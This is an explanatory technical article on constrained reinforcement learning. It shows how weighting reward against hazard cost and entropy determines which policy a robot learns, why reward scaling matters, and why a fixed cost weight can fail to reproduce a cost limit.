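# Weighting reward, hazard cost and entropy in constrained reinforcement learning

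## Return, hazard cost and entropy in one objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a hazard cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions or time spent in a danger zone. The agent then has two scores, while standard training algorithms maximize only one. A common way round this is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. Many algorithms also add a bonus for acting randomly, and the objective becomes

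J = J_R − λJ_C + αH

Here J_R is the return, a policy's average total reward. J_C is its average total hazard cost, and H is its average total entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The cost weight λ is how many units of return one unit of hazard cost cancels. The entropy coefficient α, or temperature, is how many units of return one unit of entropy is worth. A weighted sum that combines several goals into a single number is called a scalarized objective.

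### A robot, a goal and some danger zones

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, one of which is a useful running example. A robot has to drive to a goal on a floor dotted with hazards. The hazards are circles that the robot can drive through, but it incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends inside one. Separately, it receives a small reward for progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves elsewhere and the robot continues. Hazards often lie on the direct path, so the fastest way to earn reward often incurs cost.

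The state s is the robot's situation at one moment: its position and speed, and where the goal and the hazards are. An action a is a motor command. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each possible action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and each step t of it yields a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ. Two runs of one policy can differ, because the policy draws its actions at random and the layout changes from run to run. Return and cost are therefore expectations, averages over all the trajectories that the policy might produce:

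J_R = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]  and  J_C = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a signal of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The size of a cost figure depends on whether it is discounted. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that a cost limit must be on the same scale as J_C, but that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode. A robot that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards, spread evenly over the run, has an undiscounted cost of 25 but a discounted cost of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. Using 25 as the limit in the discounted problem would allow the robot to spend a quarter of its time in hazards.

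The expectation also hides how cost is spread across runs. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards on every run has an undiscounted J_C of 25, and so does one that has 39 clean runs and then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) object to expected-cost limits because averaging masks rare but catastrophic failures, and they instead limit the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. The weighted sum J, as written above, uses the plain average, so it penalizes the two robots equally.

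### A level of cost or an exchange rate

A constrained Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem of this kind, with states, actions, rewards and costs, together with a cost limit d. ("Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to give the probabilities of the next state.) The problem is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

The general definition in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough for the robot.

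In the constrained problem, the designer limits the number of unsafe steps per run. In the scalarized objective, the designer instead sets how much return makes up for one more unsafe step, and the hazard cost results from optimizing that trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. The designer can instead fix the collision rate and let the training algorithm find the fine.

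Ray and colleagues prefer setting a limit d on hazard cost to weighting it with a constant penalty λ. Their main objection to a constant penalty is that a designer cannot tell before training which value will produce the desired degree of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The limit d can be set at that point, whereas a constant λ gives as much weight to removing the last unsafe step as to removing the first.

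Still, specifying an exchange rate between return and hazard cost can be reasonable when the harm has a known price. The repair bill for a scraped bumper, for example, may be easier to defend than any particular limit on the number of scrapes. But λ is often chosen by trial and error, in which case it isn't based on a known price.

The two problems are algebraically similar. Subtracting λ(J_C − d) from the return instead of λJ_C adds the constant λd to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies stays the same as long as λ is fixed. A weight tied to a limit this way is a Lagrange multiplier, and an algorithm can raise it when cost exceeds the limit and lower it when cost is below the limit. In both problems, the designer wants a policy on the trade-off frontier, the set of return and cost pairs at which neither can improve without worsening the other.

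### What the entropy term measures

Entropy is a property of the policy's choice in a single state. For a finite set of actions it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Suppose the robot can only go north, south, east or west. If it picks each with probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If it goes north with probability 0.97 and takes each of the others with probability 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. A robot certain to go north has an entropy of zero. The H in the objective adds these figures up along the trajectory, with the same discount as reward and cost, and averages over trajectories:

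H = E[Σₜ γᵗH(π(·|sₜ))]

The sum can grow large. At γ = 0.99, a robot that always chooses evenly among the four directions accumulates an entropy of about 139, while the nearly certain robot accumulates about 17. When α = 0.01, the difference is equivalent to 1.2 units of return. When α = 1, it is equivalent to 122 units, which would outweigh the reward in many tasks.

Real robots mostly have continuous actions, such as a motor setting between −1 and 1. Entropy is then computed with an integral instead of a sum, and it can be negative. A uniform distribution over the whole interval has an entropy of about 0.69, while one over a stretch of width 0.1 has an entropy of about −2.3. The entropy bonus can therefore be a penalty for a controller that has to be precise.

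Because entropy earned later counts as well, it changes what a state is worth. The soft value of a state is its expected future total when entropy counts as reward:

V(s) = E[Q(s,a)] + αH(π(·|s))

where the expectation is over the policy's actions, and Q(s,a) is the immediate payoff of action a plus the discounted soft value of the state that follows. In the three-term objective the immediate payoff is r − λc.

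Practitioners add the entropy term for several reasons. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, the paper behind one of the most widely used algorithms of this type, argue that it makes the agent explore more widely while still abandoning clearly unpromising options. If the robot can pass a hazard equally well on the left and on the right, the term also leads the policy to give both equal probability instead of settling on one early. They also found training more consistent on a simulated humanoid, where five runs from different random starting points gave similar results with the entropy term but varied greatly with a deterministic variant that lacked it. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, list two more reasons from the literature, a smoother optimization problem and robustness to disturbances, but argue that the term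 can misdirect training when a task demands exact actions.

An entropy term in the objective changes which policy is best, and more training does not remove the effect. A user can remove the randomness after training by deploying the mode policy, which always takes the most likely action. Haarnoja and colleagues do roughly this when they evaluate their agents, using the mean of the action distribution, and it generally raised the return on a simulated four-legged walker. But the policy was still trained with the entropy bonus, and they note that its mean action need not be the best action for return alone.

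### Only the ratios matter

None of the three weights in J_R − λJ_C + αH (the first is 1) means anything by itself. Multiply every reward by a positive constant k and the objective becomes

kJ_R − λJ_C + αH = k[J_R − (λ/k)J_C + (α/k)H]

The factor k in front scales every policy's score equally, so it doesn't change which policy scores highest. Multiplying the rewards by k therefore has the same effect as dividing both coefficients by k. To keep the original preferences after rescaling the rewards, a designer has to multiply λ and α by k as well.

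A small calculation shows how much can turn on this. Set α to zero, and suppose the robot has two routes:

| Setting | Straight through (10 unsafe steps) | Detour (no unsafe steps) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 12 and 9, λ = 0.2 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 9 | straight through |
| Rewards divided by 10, λ = 0.2 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | 0.9 | detour |
| Rewards divided by 10, λ = 0.02 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.9 | straight through |

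The floor, the hazards and the task are the same in every row. Only the units of the reward changed, perhaps just to make the numbers more convenient for a neural network, but the robot now goes round the danger zones it used to drive through. Scaling the rewards up instead could have made a cautious robot reckless. A report that an agent "used λ = 0.2" is therefore uninformative without the reward scale. The units of cost matter too. If cost is counted in seconds instead of steps, at ten steps per second, the weight must be ten times as large to keep the same trade-off.

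The effect of the entropy coefficient α also depends on the scale of the reward. Haarnoja and colleagues left α out of most of their formulas because multiplying the reward by 1/α has the same effect, and they tuned this "reward scale" instead. They chose 5 for four of their simulated bodies and 10 and 20 for two versions of the humanoid, equivalent to α values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the original rewards. When they varied the scale on the four-legged walker, small rewards left the policy nearly uniform and unable to exploit the reward signal. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and stuck in a poor solution. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best policy does not depend on the reward scale.

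When the objective includes a cost term, scaling only the reward changes the tradeoff between return and cost as well as the policy's randomness. For example, raising the reward scale from 5 to 20 to make a robot less random also cuts the cost weight relative to the reward to a quarter. Lowering α instead would make the policy less random without changing the relative weights of return and cost.

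A hard limit on cost avoids part of the problem, since d is in units of cost and does not change when the rewards are rescaled. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that when rewards grow by some factor, the correct value of λ, the multiplier that enforces the limit, grows by the same factor, even though the best policy stays the same. They trained a robot on the goal task with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, without changing the settings of the algorithm that adjusts λ. Learning differed greatly across the three runs, and with the largest rewards λ had still not reached its full value when training ended. After they rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part, the three runs were nearly identical.

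The scale can also change without an engineer's intervention. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost magnitudes can shift considerably within one training run. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) makes a similar point about a fixed temperature, noting that estimated future rewards often change greatly in size as the policy improves. In such a run, the relative influence of the objective's terms on the next update changes even though the final objective stays the same.

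Some papers and programs use weights that add up to one. Dividing J_R − λJ_C by 1 + λ gives

(1 − u)J_R − uJ_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

which ranks policies in the same order. A cost weight of 1 becomes u = 0.5, and a cost weight of 9 becomes u = 0.9. Stooke and colleagues divide by 1 + λ for numerical reasons, since a large λ otherwise causes excessive changes to the policy in a single update. With an entropy term the division has to cover that term as well, giving (1 − u)J_R − uJ_C + (1 − u)αH. If a program rescales return and cost but leaves αH as it was, then at λ = 9 the entropy bonus weighs ten times as much against return as the designer intended.

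The constrained half of this framework goes back to Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which Routledge describes as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while maximizing throughput. The entropy half began as a way of modelling people. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used it to infer drivers' route preferences from noisy records of their behaviour. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended it to settings where information arrives over time. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues built soft actor-critic on the maximum entropy objective to train agents.

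## Which behaviour a fixed cost weight selects

Setting α to zero removes the entropy term, so a trajectory with return R and hazard cost C scores R − λC, where λ is the exchange rate between return and hazard cost. The best policy has the highest average score. The behaviour it produces depends on both λ and the other behaviours available to the robot.

### Three routes to the goal

Suppose the robot can reach its goal by three routes. The short route runs through the hazards, with a return of 10 and a cost of 4. The middle route clips the edge of one hazard, with a return of 7.5 and a cost of 2. The long route avoids every hazard but takes more time, with a return of 6 and a cost of 0.

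The short route scores 10 − 4λ and the long route always scores 6, so the short route scores higher when λ is below 1 and the long route does when λ is above 1. The middle route scores 7.5 − 2λ, which beats the short route only if λ is above 1.25 and the long route only if λ is below 0.75. No λ meets both conditions, so the middle route never scores highest, even though it is safer than the short route and more rewarding than the long one.

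With its return raised to 9, the middle route beats the short route when λ is above 0.5 and the long route when λ is below 1.5, so any λ between those values selects it.

| Route | Score | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 − 4λ | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle, return 7.5 | 7.5 − 2λ | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle, return 9 | 9 − 2λ | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

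The middle route scores highest at some weight only if its return is above 8. A robot that tosses a coin between the short and long routes has an average return of 8 and an average cost of 2, so its score is always halfway between theirs and never beats the better of the two. A middle route that returns slightly more than 8 scores highest only over a narrow range of weights. With a return of 8.1, the range runs from 0.95 to 1.05, and a designer who tried λ = 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 would never see the robot take that route.

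Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, has the same structure with more options. A submarine dives for one of several treasures, and the deeper ones are worth more but take longer to reach. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes its trade-off frontier as ten points in a concave shape, meaning that the middle points lie below the straight line between the two ends. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) trained agents on it with 11 weightings of treasure against time, evenly spaced across the full range, using 10 random seeds. With the weighted sum, the agents found only the two extreme solutions. A finer grid of weights would not have helped, because one of two policies is optimal for every possible weighting of the original map, as *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. That paper uses a redrawn sea floor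 on which each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of the weights.

If the designer cares only about averages, it doesn't matter that no fixed weight selects a middle route with a return of 7.5, because the coin toss has the same average cost and a higher average return. But the coin-tossing robot spends four steps in hazards on half of its runs, and a designer might well prefer two steps on every run. A designer who requires a deterministic policy cannot use the coin toss at all. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example of this kind, a one-step choice among several options in which maximizing a weighted sum misses some of the options on the frontier.

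Other ways of combining the two numbers can select the middle route. Shah and Jeewa also tested Chebyshev scalarization, which measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. With an ideal return of 10, an ideal cost of 0 and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for the short route, 4 for the long route and 2.5 for the middle route. The drawback is that a nonlinear combination is not a sum of per-step payoffs, which classical dynamic programming requires (Luo and Pappas, 2026, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*). Much of the appeal of R − λC is that it is such a sum.

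### The attainable set and the line that touches it

A picture explains the three-route result and extends it to any number of policies. Plot each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. All points with the same score k lie on the line

R = k + λC

which has slope λ and crosses the vertical axis at k. To find the best policy, slide this line upwards without tilting it until it is about to leave the set of attainable points. The last point it touches is the policy that λ selects, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is that policy's score.

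The segment from the long route at (0, 6) to the short route at (4, 10) has slope 1. A middle route at (2, 7.5) lies below this segment, so at every weight one of the two ends scores higher. A middle route at (2, 9) lies above the segment and forms a corner. The edges that meet there have slopes 1.5 and 0.5, which are the weights at which the selected route changes. Each of these weights equals the extra return per unit of extra cost between neighbouring corners.

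With three routes and a coin, it is easy to see that the attainable set has no dents. It is less obvious for a robot that makes a thousand choices in a row, because return and cost are complicated functions of the policy's action probabilities. They become simple once the policy is described by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the relative frequency of each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that a policy's value is linear in these frequencies. In the notation used here,

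J_R = Σ ν(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ)  and  J_C = Σ ν(s,a) c(s,a) / (1 − γ)

with both sums over all state-action pairs. The earlier robot with a discounted cost of 2.5, for example, has a total frequency of 0.025 on hazard states.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since the robot has to get to a state before it can spend time there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the frequencies must satisfy

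Σₐ ν(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)

where the sum on the right is over all state-action pairs (s′,a′). The left side is how often the robot is in s, and the right side is how often it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. These equations are linear, so if two sets of frequencies satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well. Conversely, every non-negative solution belongs to some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability ν(s,a)/Σₐ′ν(s,a′). The occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and so do the attainable pairs of cost and return.

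Averaging two policies' occupancy measures weights each policy's action probabilities in a state by how often that policy visits the state. Suppose one policy visits a junction three times as often as another, and each always takes a different action there. An even blend of their occupancy measures gives a policy that takes the first policy's action at that junction 75% of the time, whereas averaging their action probabilities would give 50%.

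When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the attainable set in a discounted problem is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with a deterministic policy at every corner. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, assuming that the robot has some chance of starting in any state. The sliding line always touches at least one corner, so at least one of the best policies for a fixed λ is deterministic.

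Li and colleagues also show that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ in the action taken in a single state, and Luo and Pappas prove a corresponding result for long-run average costs. This makes the frontier much easier to compute. Li and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem for one weight, then moves from corner to corner by checking policies that differ from the current one in a single state. A problem with five states and five actions has 3,125 deterministic policies, but only 20 of them differ from the current one in this way.

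Behaviour can change abruptly as λ rises, even if the action changes in only one state at a time. That state may be the junction where the short and long routes split, and a robot that changes its action there changes everything it does afterwards.

### A higher weight never raises the cost

As λ rises, the line gets steeper and the point where it touches the set moves towards lower cost. The proof takes three lines. Let one policy, with return R and cost C, be optimal at λ, and let another, with return R′ and cost C′, be optimal at a larger weight λ′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

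R − λC ≥ R′ − λC′

R′ − λ′C′ ≥ R − λ′C

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(λ′ − λ)(C − C′) ≥ 0

Since λ′ is larger than λ, C′ cannot be larger than C. Return cannot rise either, because the first inequality gives R − R′ ≥ λ(C − C′), which is at least zero.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved these results for long-run averages, with computer and communication networks in mind. But the argument above uses nothing specific to Markov decision processes. Everett had already noted in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) that multipliers work for any function over any set. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. For the robot, a policy with the highest score at some positive λ has the highest return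 of all policies that cost no more than it does. If another policy had a higher return at the same or lower cost, it would also have a higher score.

The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. It covers optimal policies, and a trained agent may be some way from optimal, so two training runs can come out in the wrong order. It also covers only the total cost. Suppose a higher λ moves the robot from a route with three steps in a puddle to one with two steps at the edge of a staircase. The total falls from 3 to 2, as the proof requires, but time near the staircase rises from 0 to 2. If the cost signal counts both hazards equally, raising the weight has made the robot more dangerous. (The proof also survives a fixed entropy bonus if R + αH replaces R, although return on its own could then rise.)

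### Flat stretches and jumps

The same ideas show how the best score depends on the weight. Define

g(λ) = max over policies of (J_R − λJ_C)

On a graph with λ on the horizontal axis, each policy's score is a straight line that equals its return at λ = 0 and has slope −J_C. The best score g is the upper edge of these lines. It is convex because any policy's score halfway between two weights is the average of its scores at those weights, so the best score there cannot exceed the average of the two best scores. With finitely many deterministic policies, g consists of finitely many straight pieces. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface for weighted sums in general, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the result for discounted problems with any number of objectives.

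The slope of each piece of g is minus the cost of the selected policy. When the middle route returns 9, the slope is −4 up to λ = 0.5, −2 from there to λ = 1.5, and 0 afterwards. When it returns 7.5, the slope changes directly from −4 to 0 at λ = 1.

In a finite problem, then, the optimal cost and return stay constant over a range of weights and jump at the thresholds, where two policies tie. With the weaker middle route, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 does not change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts the return from 10 to 6 and the cost from 4 to 0. The best score only falls from 6.04 to 6, so a designer who watches only the combined score would miss the switch. Xu (2025) proves more generally, in *The Policy Cliff*, that the optimal values change continuously with the reward function, while the optimal policy can jump unless an entropy term smooths it.

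Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, found the same pattern in a communication problem. An agent decides when to send updates over an unreliable channel, and λ is the penalty for each transmission. As λ increases, the optimal transmission rate stays constant between breakpoints and never rises. They warn that the policies on either side of a jump in this rate "can behave quite differently".

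*Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) calls manual tuning brittle because small changes in the coefficients can lead to different optimal behaviour. This is true near a threshold, but elsewhere the designer can keep changing a weight without any effect. *SURF* (2026) notes that many nearby weights can yield nearly identical outcomes, which weakens search methods that use the spacing between past solutions to choose the next weight.

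A better search uses the fact that each route's score is a straight line in λ. In the three-route problem, the short route is best at λ = 0 and scores 10 − 4λ, while the long route is best at very large weights and always scores 6. These lines cross at λ = 1, so the search solves the problem there next. If the best score is 6, no other route scores higher at any weight, and the search ends. If the middle route returns 9, it scores 7 at λ = 1, and its line crosses the others at 0.5 and 1.5. Solving at those two weights finds no higher score, so five solutions are enough to identify the best route at every weight. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this idea to choose which weights to train on, and calls the crossing points corner weights.

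Thresholds also move when the environment changes. Suppose λ is 1.01, just high enough that the robot takes the long route. If one hazard shrinks slightly and the short route's cost drops from 4 to 3.9, the short route scores about 6.06 and the robot goes back to driving through the hazards. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) has a similar example, in which an agent on a treadmill can reach a reward only if it outruns the belt. At most belt speeds, a small change doesn't affect the best policy, but if the agent is barely faster than the belt, a slight increase in belt speed changes the best policy completely.

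The jumps occur because the robot has a limited set of routes. Suppose it could instead pass the hazards at any distance, with returns of 6 + 2√C for every cost C from 0 to 4. The long and short routes are still the ends of this frontier, but a smooth curve now joins them. For weights above 0.5, the line touches the curve at C = 1/λ², so raising λ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the cost only from 1 to about 0.98.

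## Why a fixed cost weight cannot always reproduce a cost limit

Suppose the designer of the three-route robot limits it to an average of two steps per run in hazards, so d = 2. The designer could look for the weight λ whose best policy has a cost of 2, and then train on J_R − λJ_C. A well-known theorem gives a guarantee that is weaker than it looks, and it does not ensure that this method will work.

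### Zero duality gap

Take the Lagrangian score J_R − λ(J_C − d), which is the weighted sum plus the constant λd. If a policy stays within the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, so its score is at least its return. The highest score over all policies,

D(λ) = max over policies of [J_R − λ(J_C − d)]

is therefore at least the best return within the limit, whatever λ is. The λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible is the optimal multiplier, λ*. The duality gap is the difference between D(λ*) and the best return within the limit.

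With d = 2 and the weaker middle route, the short route scores 10 − 2λ, the long route 6 + 2λ and the middle route 7.5. The maximum of these scores is smallest at λ = 1, where the short and long routes both score 8. The best policy within the limit chooses each of those two routes half the time and also returns 8, so the gap is zero.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the agent may use any stochastic policy. The proof relies on the set of occupancy measures being convex, which makes the best return a concave function of the cost limit. This concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the gap is zero.

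Fixed weights and cost limits therefore trace the same trade-off frontier, although Paternain and colleagues warn that the relationship between a weight and the matching limit "is not trivial". A policy with the highest score at λ* may still break the limit, because the theorem only equates the best return within the limit with the lowest upper bound on that return.

The third assumption rarely holds exactly, because practical policies are neural networks with finitely many parameters. Suppose a network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of ε. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value then falls short of the best return by at most

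(B_R + λB_C) ε / (1 − γ)

where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. If all three equal 1, an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 allows a shortfall of 2, on returns that cannot exceed 100.

They tested the result in a grid world where an agent reaches its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a long, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the best policy for each λ exactly, the gap vanished. When they made the policy treat blocks of neighbouring cells as one state, the gap grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also concede that commonly used networks cannot approximate every policy, because they mostly output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance.

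### Ties at the right weight

At λ = 1, a robot that takes the short route with probability p has a return of 6 + 4p and a cost of 4p, so its weighted score is 6 for every value of p.

| Probability of the short route | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1 | 6.1 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 6 | 5.8 |
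| 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 |

At λ = 1, the coin toss ties for best with driving through the hazards on every run and with never doing so. At any other weight, one of those two extremes is best. Even an algorithm that maximizes the weighted sum perfectly can therefore return a policy with twice the permitted cost, or one that gives up two units of return unnecessarily.

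Whether this happens depends on where the limit falls. If the middle route returns 9, a limit of 2 matches its cost exactly, and it scores highest for any λ between 0.5 and 1.5. If the limit is tightened to 1, the best policy mixes the long and middle routes equally. That policy scores highest only at λ = 1.5, where every other mixture of the two ties with it, so no fixed λ singles it out. A finite problem has finitely many corners on its frontier, so most limits fall between two of them.

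Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with only two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move right, and in R it can only stay. To keep things simple, it cares about just one step (γ = 0). The main reward is 0 for staying in L and 1 for anything else. A second reward, which must average at least 0, is the same except that moving right earns −1. If the agent starts in L with probability β and stays there with probability p, the second reward averages

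(1 − β) − β(1 − p)

When β = 0.75, starts in R contribute 0.25, which is enough to offset moving right on a third of the starts in L, so the best p is 2/3. For any β above 0.5, the best p is (2β − 1)/β. When β is between 0.5 and 1, the best policy has to randomize, because always moving right breaks the limit and never moving right earns less reward than the limit allows. The best policy in L also depends on how often the agent starts in R, which cannot happen with a single reward.

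If the second reward is added to the first with weight λ, only the term (1 − λ)β(1 − p) in the total depends on p. The agent always moves right when λ is below 1 and never does when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every p gives the same total. The optimal multiplier is thus 1 for every β between 0.5 and 1, while the correct p ranges from 0 to 1, so knowing the multiplier does not help the designer find p.

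Szepesvári uses the example to show that finding the optimal multiplier and then solving the resulting single-reward problem can give the wrong policy. A single-reward problem always has a deterministic solution, so this method can return a deterministic policy even when every such policy is wrong for the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, but Bob can exploit her unless she does the same. Similarly, the right policy is one that leaves no reason to change λ. The short route doesn't meet this condition at λ = 1, because its cost exceeds the limit and raising λ would lower its Lagrangian score.

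Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general result that the policies with the highest score at λ* include every solution of the constrained problem but can also include policies that don't solve it. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From a site it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to one of the sites. Choosing between the two moves at random solves the problem. A designer cannot reliably get this behaviour by rewarding each step at the base with 1 and each step at a site with a fixed weight for that site. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If either is above 1, the agent settles permanently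 at the site with the larger weight. If both equal 1, all policies tie because every step earns the same reward.

They expect such ties to be common, because constrained problems often require randomizing. They propose adjusting the weights continually while the agent runs, so that it switches between policies and meets its requirements on average over time.

### When the robot has to commit to one route

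Szepesvári notes that randomizing is hard to justify in many applications. If a random draw decides what each visitor to a website sees, or how a self-driving car behaves, the operator faces questions about accountability and explainability.

Without the coin toss, the best route within the cost limit of 2 is the middle one, which has a return of 7.5, but no fixed weight selects it. The lowest upper bound is still 8, so the duality gap is now 0.5. This does not contradict the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which requires all stochastic policies to be available.

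Requiring deterministic policies also makes the constrained problem harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that checking whether a deterministic policy can meet a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof turns the classic problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once into a constrained problem. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point. Two limits fix its discounted total at the value it gets by returning after exactly N steps, where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy meets both limits only if it makes such a round trip.

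Neural network training has a similar difficulty, because it normally produces one network and not a mixture of several. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing against fixed penalty weights in deep learning, illustrate it with a problem in one variable. Choose x between 0 and π/2 to

minimize cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

where ε is between 0 and 1. Here cos(x) is the loss and sin(x) is the cost. Since the cosine falls as x grows, the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin(ε). At ε = 0.6 that is about 0.64, with a loss of 0.8. The fixed-weight version is to minimize

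cos(x) + c sin(x)

This function is concave on the whole interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the cost is 0 but the loss is as large as possible.

Setting the weight to the correct multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), does not help. When ε = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75, and the two ends score 1 and 0.75 while the true solution scores 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25. Lower scores are better, but the function is concave, so the true solution, where its slope is zero, has the highest score.

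In this example, a mixture that chooses x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise would beat the constrained solution, with an average cost of 0.6 and an average loss of only 0.4. The example's relevance to reinforcement learning therefore depends on which mixtures a policy can represent. A network that can assign any probabilities to a handful of discrete actions comes close to satisfying the assumptions of Paternain and colleagues, but one that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles does not, because it cannot steer left half of the time and right the other half. A curve centred between the two would often send the robot straight ahead, into whatever the two routes were meant to avoid.

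### Searching for a weight, and lowering it

Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with no more than 50% of its connections active, and searched for a penalty weight that would bring it to within one percentage point of that target. They began with weights of 0.001 and 1, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

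| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

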